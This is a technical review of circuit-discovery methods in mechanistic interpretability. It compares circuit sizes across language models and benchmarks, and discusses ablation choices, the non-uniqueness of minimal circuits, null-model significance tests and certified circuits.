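In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied a task based on meaning. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing or an event. They scored each model by its average logit on 400 to 450 nouns for people minus its average on a similar number of inanimate nouns. They then ranked the edges and kept the smallest circuit they tested that reached 85% faithfulness.

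The table compares their circuits with three that *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found in unmodified models. Both studies use attention heads and MLPs as nodes and replace the values on removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt.

| Model | Task | Requirement | Edges kept | Edges in graph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Animacy | 85% faithfulness | 1,342 | 11,611 | 11.6% |
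| Llama 3.2 3B | Animacy | 85% faithfulness | 16,806 | 238,323 | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Animacy | 85% faithfulness | 4,992 | 46,326 | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Animacy | 85% faithfulness | 12,017 | 689,599 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | Indirect object | 95% accuracy | 256 | 2,041 | 12.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | Subject-verb agreement | Accuracy within 5 points of the full graph | 240 | 2,041 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Python docstrings | Accuracy within 5 points of the full graph | 798 | 13,833 | 5.8% |

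The graph sizes for the animacy task follow from each model's number of layers and heads. (Punzo and colleagues give a range of 7 to 13% for the three models other than Qwen.)

GPT-2 Small has two different edge totals because Senthil Kumar gives all the heads in a layer a single shared input, while Punzo and colleagues give each head its own. Under Senthil Kumar's method, Qwen 3 4B has 43,993 edges instead of 689,599. Edge fractions from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

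The animacy circuits could also be smaller than the table suggests. Punzo and colleagues tested only a limited set of sizes, spaced further apart as they grew. The first Llama circuit to pass had a faithfulness of 92%, so a smaller one might have passed too. The tests also used only the sentence pairs that each model got right, so the circuits don't cover the models' failures. Every model got fewer than half of the pairs right.

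Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges was enough to break the behaviour, reducing faithfulness to below 6% in all four models. In Qwen 3 4B, which needs about 12,000 edges to do the task, faithfulness fell to 1.5%, while the most damaging of the other groups of 20 left it at 58%. One of the highest-ranked edges carries the input into the first MLP, and cutting such an early connection probably deprives many later components of input they depend on. Disabling a behaviour may therefore require finding far fewer edges than explaining it.

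### Scores on a common benchmark

Separate studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show which tasks need large circuits. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues removes some of these differences. One of its scores is the area between a method's faithfulness curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, across all circuit sizes. If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 at some size, the score would equal that size, so a score of 0.03 very roughly means needing 3% of the edges.

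*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives updated results for the benchmark. These are the best scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of its four models.

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.00 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice questions about an object's colour | 0.09 |
| School science questions, easy set | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard set | 0.18 |
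| Any of these, with randomly chosen edges | 0.74 to 0.75 |

The tasks that most resemble ordinary use have the worst scores. These tasks may involve more of the network, or current methods may be worse at finding their circuits. Some evidence supports the second explanation. On the easy science questions, the best score for the smaller Gemma 2 2B was 0.03, from a method that nobody submitted for Llama on that task. Real faithfulness curves rise gradually and can go above 1, so scores convert to sizes only approximately.

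The benchmark isn't well suited to very small circuits either. Four-fifths of the range of circuit sizes it covers is above 20% of the network, so a method could find much better circuits at 0.5% of the network and barely change its score.

The benchmark's other score, the area under the curve, measures how well circuits do the task rather than how closely they match the model. On the indirect object task, the best method for GPT-2 Small scored 2.43, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. They could do this by leaving out the negative name movers, as ACDC did when it scored circuits by logit difference.

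### Larger models

Circuits in larger models tend to contain a smaller share of the model's edges, but not fewer edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, circuits in the three larger models all contain a smaller share of the edges than in GPT-2 Small, but 4 to 13 times as many edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports that the share falls from 30.9% in Pythia-70m to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4b, though not with every increase in model size.

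The circuit's share of the edges falls partly because nearly every component can send its output to every later one, so the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Qwen 3 4B's graph has 59 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small's, but its animacy circuit is only 9 times as large as GPT-2 Small's. The share therefore falls by a factor of almost 7, even though the larger circuit is much harder to read.

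To someone inspecting a circuit, the absolute number of edges matters more. Even at one minute per edge, checking the 12,017 edges in Qwen's circuit would take about 200 hours, and the researcher would still have to work out how they fit together.

### Thresholds and search methods

Requiring a circuit to match the model slightly more faithfully can add thousands of edges. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses a two-stage search to find the circuit behind a language model's refusals. It combines a 699-edge graph that reconstructs an internal refusal signal with a larger graph of what happens downstream of that signal. The table compares the two-stage search with a single search from input to output.

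| Edges | Faithfulness, two-stage search | Faithfulness, direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The two-stage search needed 8,199 edges to reach 84% and more than 8,699 to reach 85%. The direct search needed 21,605 edges to reach 86.5%, about twice as many as the two-stage search used for almost the same result. Adding edges doesn't always help, and the direct search's circuit got worse when it grew from 8,699 edges to 10,699.

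The indirect object task gives a sharper example. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge. On GPT-2 Small it scores 0.03 in the shared task, which suggests that a few percent of the edges are enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP for the same task and model, apparently keeping 5% of the edges, but its circuits had faithfulness of −0.12 for one order of the names and 0.12 for the other, about as bad as an empty circuit. The studies differ in their prompts and in how they turn scores into circuits, and these differences evidently have a large effect on the results.

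### Granularity

The usual graphs have the same edges at every position in the text, so a circuit that uses a connection at one position must include it at all of them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gave each position its own edges. On a year-comparison task, the resulting circuits in GPT-2 Small had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful.

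Ignoring positions can also hide important edges. If an edge has a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores add up to 0 and the search discards the edge. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for the indirect object task with and without this cancellation, and 17% of the edges in the top 1% changed. Repeating one ranking on different samples of prompts changed only 4%.

Finer nodes don't always give smaller circuits, because they also let researchers trace more of the network. A diagram of a few familiar features can look small only because researchers didn't trace the rest. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied a transformer trained on gene activity instead of text. An earlier study had traced 30 features from one layer, chosen because they matched known biology, and found 52,116 edges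 to features in later layers. Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 active features in that layer and found 1,393,850 edges, despite searching only three later layers instead of twelve. Of the 20 features with the most edges, eight matched no known biological process, so the earlier selection would have missed them.

### Zeros and averages

Miller and colleagues warned about the choice of ablation in 2024, and *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. The network it studies models the fruit fly's visual system and estimates how things are moving. It has 604 connections between cell types, few enough to ablate each one separately and measure its effect.

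Dhawan searched ten trained versions of the model for sets of connections that could do the job alone. A set had to match the full model on at least six of eight clips. A match meant that the set's estimate was within 45 degrees of the full model's in direction and between half and twice as strong.

| Value that replaces the other connections | How the set was chosen | Connections needed (median) |
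|---|---|---|
| Zero | Highest measured effect when ablated alone | 320 |
| Zero | Highest score from integrated gradients | 320 |
| Zero | Highest score from EAP | All 604 |
| Zero | Added one by one to improve the match | None found with up to 60 |
| Average over the same clip | Added one by one to improve the match | 4.5, in 16 of 20 searches |

The mechanism is more than half of the network or all of it in the first three rows, but only four or five connections in the last. However, only 3 of the 16 small sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the other 13 couldn't have used the image. Their results came from the average values instead. These averages were taken from the same clip that the set was meant to process and differed between clips, so they carried information about the motion.

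The large sets may be wrong too, since some of the 320 connections may only keep the other cells within their normal range. Ranking connections by their separate effects also leaves out how they work together. The result is strong evidence that the choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit looks tiny or enormous, but it doesn't establish the true size of the fly model's mechanism.

A one-sided test of faithfulness also produced misleadingly small circuits. Dhawan required a circuit to keep at least 80% of the full model's output but set no upper limit, and searches found circuits of two to eight connections that passed. Some of their outputs were over 1,000 times too large, and the circuits matched the full model on at most two of the eight clips.

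Language models have a milder version of the leak, because the ablated edges still carry whatever information the corrupted prompt shares with the original to the output. The 12,017 edges in Qwen 3 4B therefore account for its preference between people and things, but not for its prediction that a noun should come next. The circuit would probably be larger if the ablation also removed this shared information. Senthil Kumar found that, in unmodified models, circuits that survive other kinds of ablation generally keep most of the graph.

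### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead draw a separate graph for each prompt, using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a replacement model, which uses a large set of learned features in place of the MLPs. For a given prompt, they then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (which rescale the residual stream) at their values from the original model. This makes each feature's effect on the next proportional to its strength, so the researchers can calculate the weight of every edge directly.

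The features never reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes, which hold the difference between the original MLP's output and the features' version of it. Error nodes make the graph's output match the model's exactly, but they have no incoming edges, so the graph leaves unexplained whatever part of an answer comes from them.

An unpruned graph is far too large to read, so a program removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Readers then group similar features by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs of a production language model gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

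The frozen values also make these graphs smaller than a full explanation would be. In the indirect object task, a graph with frozen attention can show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but it omits the mechanism that selects the name, in which the S-inhibition heads shift the name movers' attention away from "John".

### Shrinking a circuit by training

If a circuit is too large to study, further training can sometimes shrink it. Gao and colleagues trained whole models to be sparse from the start. Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, instead takes an existing model and concentrates one behaviour at a time:

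1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, until the model's outputs through the remaining edges match the original model's. The original weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 points and the model predicts other text almost as well as before. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

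Senthil Kumar tried this on four tasks in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller than those found by the best-known search method in 30 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 8. Without the adapter, the same procedure gave circuits about 7 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search. The table gives the number of edges left in four of the models.

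| Model | Edges in graph | Indirect object | Subject-verb agreement | Repeated words | Python docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,745 | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

The GPT-2 circuit for docstrings was right only 44% of the time. Across all eight models, the condensed circuit's size had no clear relationship to the graph's size.

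Senthil Kumar also lists full-size circuits for agreement from the unmodified models. In four of the eight models (Llama 3.2 3B and all three sizes of Qwen 3), the circuit includes every edge in the graph. The average reduction must come from different circuits, because going from 43,993 edges to 190 would be a reduction by a factor of more than 230, and the largest factor the paper gives for agreement is 31. Accuracy on this task doesn't fall steadily as edges are removed, so a different selection rule can probably select the whole network instead of a moderate-sized circuit.

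Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 condensed circuits with at most 13 edges each, which would be infeasible for larger circuits. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. In the worst of the other eight, the method had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

It is less clear that a condensed circuit explains the original model, though the evidence from outputs is fairly good. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of 11 cases, they also predicted the original model's mistakes better than equally small circuits taken from that model did. Nearly all of their edges already ranked highly before the training.

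The edge counts do not include the adapter, which changes weights throughout the model. It adds about 1 to 2% more parameters. For GPT-2 Small, that is 2.4 million unexplained parameters, compared with 58 edges in the circuit. The adapted models also predicted ordinary text somewhat worse, and some condensed circuits failed completely under mean ablation.

For the indirect object task, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It keeps all three name movers but drops three of the eight backups and both previous-token heads. Senthil Kumar then used interchange interventions to change the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The answer changed as the published algorithm predicts in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% for the unmodified GPT-2, which the algorithm was meant to describe.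 The training may have removed other routes that the original model uses, and an explanation of GPT-2 would have to include those.

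## Whether the smallest circuit is the true one

A search for small circuits can find one that the network doesn't use. The search compares a huge number of subgraphs and keeps one that gives the right answers with few parts. With most of the network switched off, those parts may reach the answers in a way they never do when the whole network is running. Even when a small circuit matches something in the network, other circuits of about the same size may match it equally well.

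### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In 2026, another researcher repeated Gao and colleagues' work on sparse transformers, using models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did. The circuits were also easy to read, but further tests showed that some were inaccurate descriptions of the models they came from.

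One task was to choose a pronoun, such as "she" after "when Rita went home," and a circuit of about 10 nodes did this well. The researcher then changed the targets to nonsense, so that the circuit had to write "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Nothing in the stories would teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and this one performs a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

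The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name. A pronoun circuit included this head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its other nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. It therefore doesn't show that the full model attends specifically to the name.

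Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One node responded only to women's names in its circuit, but responded to men's names in the full model. Another node seemed to detect questions, and its circuit used it to suppress the question mark. In the full model, that node's activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

The most worrying result came from a simplified version of the indirect object task. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts with one man and one woman. On such prompts, a model can get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

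| Prompts | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man and one woman | Right | Right | 89% right |
| Two men or two women | Right | Wrong | 81% right |

The full model does well on both kinds of prompt, so it can't be relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with the same settings but different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched, so they followed the rule that the full model doesn't use. Since only the starting points differed, chance decided which rule a reader would have seen.

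These results are evidence against the pruning method rather than sparse training. They may also depend on the ablation. The replication replaced missing values with zeros, which usually gave much smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes.

### How ablated parts cancel

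Leaving a node out of a circuit changes the network, and the search determines which nodes are removed. With only 30 optional nodes, there are about a billion sets it could remove. For almost any target output, removing some of those sets will bring the network's output close to it.

Suppose that after a man's name, node P raises the score for "is" by 2 and node Q lowers it by 2. In the full model they cancel, so the name's gender has no effect on "is". But a circuit with P but not Q will favour "is" after every man's name. A nonsense circuit could arise from keeping only one of two nodes that cancel.

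Cancellation can also hide parts that matter. Suppose component X adds 3 to the score of the right answer and component Y subtracts 3, much as name movers and negative name movers do in GPT-2 Small. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a search for a small circuit will drop them. Someone who later disables Y in the real model will see the score rise by 3, which they could not have predicted from the circuit.

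One fix is to ablate a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit on each run, instead of all of them, and require the circuit to work every time. The circuit with P then fails whenever Q stays on. If the circuit leaves out X and Y, about half of the random subsets will include one without the other and shift the score by 3, so the circuit has to include both. Circuits that pass this test will therefore often be larger.

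A stricter version uses an adversary to find the most damaging selection, as researchers did when they split a language model's weights into pieces. The adversary needs limits because every network contains small random effects. If it could choose a new selection for each input, it might combine these effects until even a correct circuit failed. Requiring a single selection for a whole batch of inputs is one way to prevent this. The result still depends on how long the adversary searches, as it did in that language model.

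Normalisation can also make pruned circuits look better than they are. Just before the output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. In the full model, many nodes may each push the stream slightly towards the right answer. If pruning removes most of them, the stream shrinks and the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes seem to be enough. When the replication held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. These circuits also handled names of the same gender better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale doesn't solve the problem by itself.

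### Comparison with a network that has no mechanism

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. The flexible alignment maps that matched untrained language models to an algorithm are one example. Researchers have also found that removing the right parts of an image network with random weights can make it good at a task it was never trained for.

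The natural test is to run the same method on a null model, as Conmy and colleagues did when they introduced ACDC. They shuffled the weights within a trained network, which destroys its behaviour but keeps its activations at roughly their normal size, and ran the search on this "reset" network. If a search finds a good circuit there, it must be constructing the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers choose a score for the explanation, such as faithfulness, and run the same method on B null networks. Then

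p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means that the method rarely does this well when there is nothing to find. With B null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to go below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes. In BERT, a language model from 2018, probes could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer far better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network preserves much of the information in the words, and a probe can use it, so this result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

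The choice of null model determines what a test measures. In Pythia-160M, a probe can estimate where a place is from the model's representation of its name. The input embeddings, which represent the words before any layer has processed them, account for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than that. This comparison therefore tests what the trained layers add. To test everything the model has learned, the researchers would have to randomise the embeddings too.

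The same formula could make a circuit's size more informative if the score were the minimum number of nodes needed to reach a fixed loss and the nulls were nonsense tasks. The replication in effect did this with one nonsense task, which needed about 30 nodes, compared with 10 for the real task. But with only one null, p can't be lower than 0.5. If 20 nonsense tasks all needed more than 10 nodes, p would be about 0.048, which would be reasonable evidence that the small circuit depends on something the model has learned.

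Random circuits of the same size are an easier comparison to beat, because a random set of edges may not even connect the input to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that all 75 of its circuits did better than each of 100 random sets with as many edges. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) applied a broader set of tests to six published circuits, checking whether each circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand passed, but circuits discovered in trained transformers met the requirements only to varying degrees.

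Even a good null model detects only some kinds of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds, and the table illustrates them with circuits.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the data or random seed | 100 pruning runs find different rules | Repeated runs and ordinary statistics |
| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits badly | Whole neurons can't separate functions that share neurons | Reporting the remaining error and allowing other kinds of part |
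| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two duplicate nodes is enough | More kinds of intervention |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement answers a different question | A circuit gets the right pronouns, and a researcher concludes that the model uses the same rule | Null models and tests of the claim itself |

The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. A null model can show that a method finds more in a trained network than in a random one, but not which of several good circuits in the trained network is the right one.

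### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations can fit one network by studying networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

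They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is low, medium or high, depending on the inputs. If we count only the high value as 1, the neuron might be an AND gate. If we count medium as 1 too, it might be an OR gate. Each choice also affects how we can interpret the neurons in the next layer. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

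Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as the algorithms' variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm. They excluded any match contained in another that assigned values to more of the activations, so these aren't trivial variations on one another.

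The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network. The table gives the median for networks trained on a single logic gate.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Interpretations of circuits | Matches to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit counts are lower limits, because listing the densest circuits would have taken too long. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

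Many of the 85 circuits for XOR are larger than necessary, since the full network is one of them. Preferring small circuits would therefore rule out some of the explanations, but Méloux and colleagues report that more than one would remain. They also question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

A larger network with more to do might have fewer competing explanations, since a two-input gate has only four possible inputs and therefore few cases in which two explanations could disagree. When one network had to learn several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. Greater size didn't remove the problem by itself, as the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

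### Circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small. They trained a switch for each edge to find a circuit that could do the indirect object task with all other edges set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for using any edge from the first circuit.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. About 64% of the heads and MLPs in either circuit were in both, so the circuits differed mainly in how their components were connected.

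On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their edges. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the indirect object task, and only 11 edges were in all of them. The circuits from 20 searches without the penalty had only 20 edges in common, so the penalty was not the only cause of the low overlap. Arbitrary choices also affected other search methods. ACDC found different circuits when it tested the heads within a layer in a different order, though these heads run in parallel and have no natural order.

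Part of the variety comes from a weak test of faithfulness, which only required these circuits to give the right name a higher score than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used Bhaskar and colleagues' method with a similar goal, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%, though the circuits still differed. The stricter test may bring the search closer to one mechanism, or it may make every circuit include the same edges for predicting words in general.

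### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also took the 11 edges that all the circuits shared and searched for the smallest subset that still worked. It had three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, this head is one of the two negative name movers, which make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. The three-edge circuit probably works because it leaves out the head's query and key. Without them, the head attends equally to every word. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the full model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely.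 If this explanation is right, the head's effect in the smallest circuit is the opposite of its effect in the full model.

The three edges were not completely replaceable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits without the three edges, they found none with more than 80% accuracy until they searched separately for each order of the names. So whether the model can do the task without these edges depends on whether we treat the two orders as one task.

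### An argument that such circuits must exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many different circuits. It relies on three assumptions:

- Each edge adds its own contribution to the residual stream, and we can ignore normalisation.
- The effect of a circuit on the logits is roughly the sum of separate effects from its edges.
- The right answer leads every other answer by at least γ, and running only the circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2. The circuit therefore gives the same answer as the full model.

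The argument then counts. Among E edges, there are many possible circuits with exactly s edges. Round the effect of each circuit on each logit to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. If B is the largest effect that any edge can have on a logit, the number of different rounded results is at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ,

where D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits considered for each. (The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.) If there are more circuits than results, two circuits must have nearly the same effect. If there are enough more, some pair with the same rounded result will also have few edges in common.

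This argument guarantees such pairs only when there are enough circuits, a condition that is hard to meet. The proof uses a simple graph with one edge for each head and MLP, which gives GPT-2 Small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The formula allows at least two rounded values for each logit, so even if we consider only the two names' logits, 78 prompts are enough to bring the bound to 2¹⁵⁶. At that point the argument no longer guarantees a pair. A graph with more edges would raise the limit on prompts but not remove it.

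The counting shows that two circuits have similar effects, but both could differ from the full model in the same way. Their match to the full model comes from the third assumption. The theorem therefore explains well why low-overlap circuits could be common, but the actual circuits in GPT-2 Small are much stronger evidence that they are.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The researchers used five sets of words: four grouped by frequency, from rare to very common, and one that mixed the four groups. They ran ACDC three times for each set in five Pythia models.

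Circuits found with words of similar frequency shared slightly more edges than circuits found with words of different frequencies, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. We might conclude from the diagrams alone that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Further tests gave almost no support to that conclusion. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one group of words. Adding them to the edges shared by all the conditions improved copying in the other groups 81 to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly all the circuits' accuracy. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state between prompts. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts used words from the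 same group.

Repeating the search on similar data also changed the circuits without changing what they could do. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, but each circuit worked equally well on the data from the other runs.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table instead, depending on the prompt's first token. Seven models learned both methods. In six of them, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and the table depended on MLPs. The same tests then showed a clear difference between the circuits for the two methods, which shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one method. Edges specific to one method didn't help with the other.

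An overlap of 21% can therefore mean that there are two mechanisms, but low overlap doesn't always mean this. Circuits from different word groups in the largest Pythia model shared only 37% of their edges and still seemed to do the same thing. Better evidence comes from testing whether each circuit works on the other's inputs and whether their internal states are interchangeable.

The usual way of testing circuits can hide this variety because it often keeps every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. In the largest Pythia model, keeping the extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, so many of the connections that produced this accuracy were missing from the circuit diagram.

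This is good evidence against counting every new circuit as a new mechanism, but it comes from copying and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. It doesn't show that the low-overlap circuits of Chen and colleagues share a mechanism. Those circuits ran with every other edge set to zero, while the copying circuits received values from corrupted prompts. The three-edge circuit also seems to work quite differently from the full model, so at least some of the variety probably comes from rules that exist only after pruning.

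### Different data and stable circuits

Conversely, one circuit can contain several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this by mixing two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what is in box D. Each circuit in the table contains 5% of the model's edges.

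| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for the mixture is as small as the other two and at least as faithful on both tasks, so we can't tell from its size or faithfulness that it combines two mechanisms. Comparing edges does show this, since the circuit shares 15% of its edges only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both.

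A single task can hide a mixture in the same way. The researchers wrote different versions of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with a passive sentence, and found a separate circuit for each version. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for finding the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the last. The share of edges two circuits had in common was again a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's versions, with a median of 54% for pairs that worked in both directions and 55% for pairs that worked in only one.

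Another way to deal with differences between datasets is to keep only the parts of a circuit that appear reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times, and record how often each node or edge appears in the circuit.
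3. Include a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ, and otherwise make no decision.

If a part is in or out under this rule, a theorem guarantees with high confidence that nobody can reverse the decision by adding, removing or replacing up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

examples, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. This guarantee requires a search that gives consistent results even when it sees only about a tenth of the data.

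Leaving out the undecided parts made the circuits smaller and often better. In GPT-2 Small, they had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were at least as accurate. In image models, they were up to 56% more accurate on unusual kinds of images. These smaller circuits were more reliable, perhaps because the unstable parts reflected accidents of the dataset. For example, an ordinary circuit for recognising crocodiles included a neuron for birds, while the stable circuit kept one for teeth.

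But the certificate covers only whether the same parts would be chosen again. A search that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass. The guarantee also applies to one search method at a time, so two methods could produce different circuits that are both stable. The certificates in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead guarantee that a particular circuit stays faithful when its inputs change slightly, but not that another dataset would lead to the same circuit.

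### What size cannot decide

A small circuit is informative if the search could easily have failed to find one. The 10-node pronoun circuit would be impressive if the same search needed hundreds of nodes for nonsense tasks, but it is less impressive when 30 are enough. Prompts with two men or two women also make the test harder, because a circuit that uses the wrong rule fails on them, however small it is. Requiring the circuit to work while random parts of the rest of the network stay on prevents the search from succeeding by removing one of two components that cancel each other out. These requirements will usually make the smallest acceptable circuit larger, but its size will be more informative about the model.

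A network can have more than one smallest circuit. In a toy model, two nodes, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} are equally small, and each gives the right output for every input. Testing more inputs can't separate them, and neither can switching the other node off at random, since the output is right either way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats the two nodes alike can choose between them, so a measure that assigns them the same size can't either.

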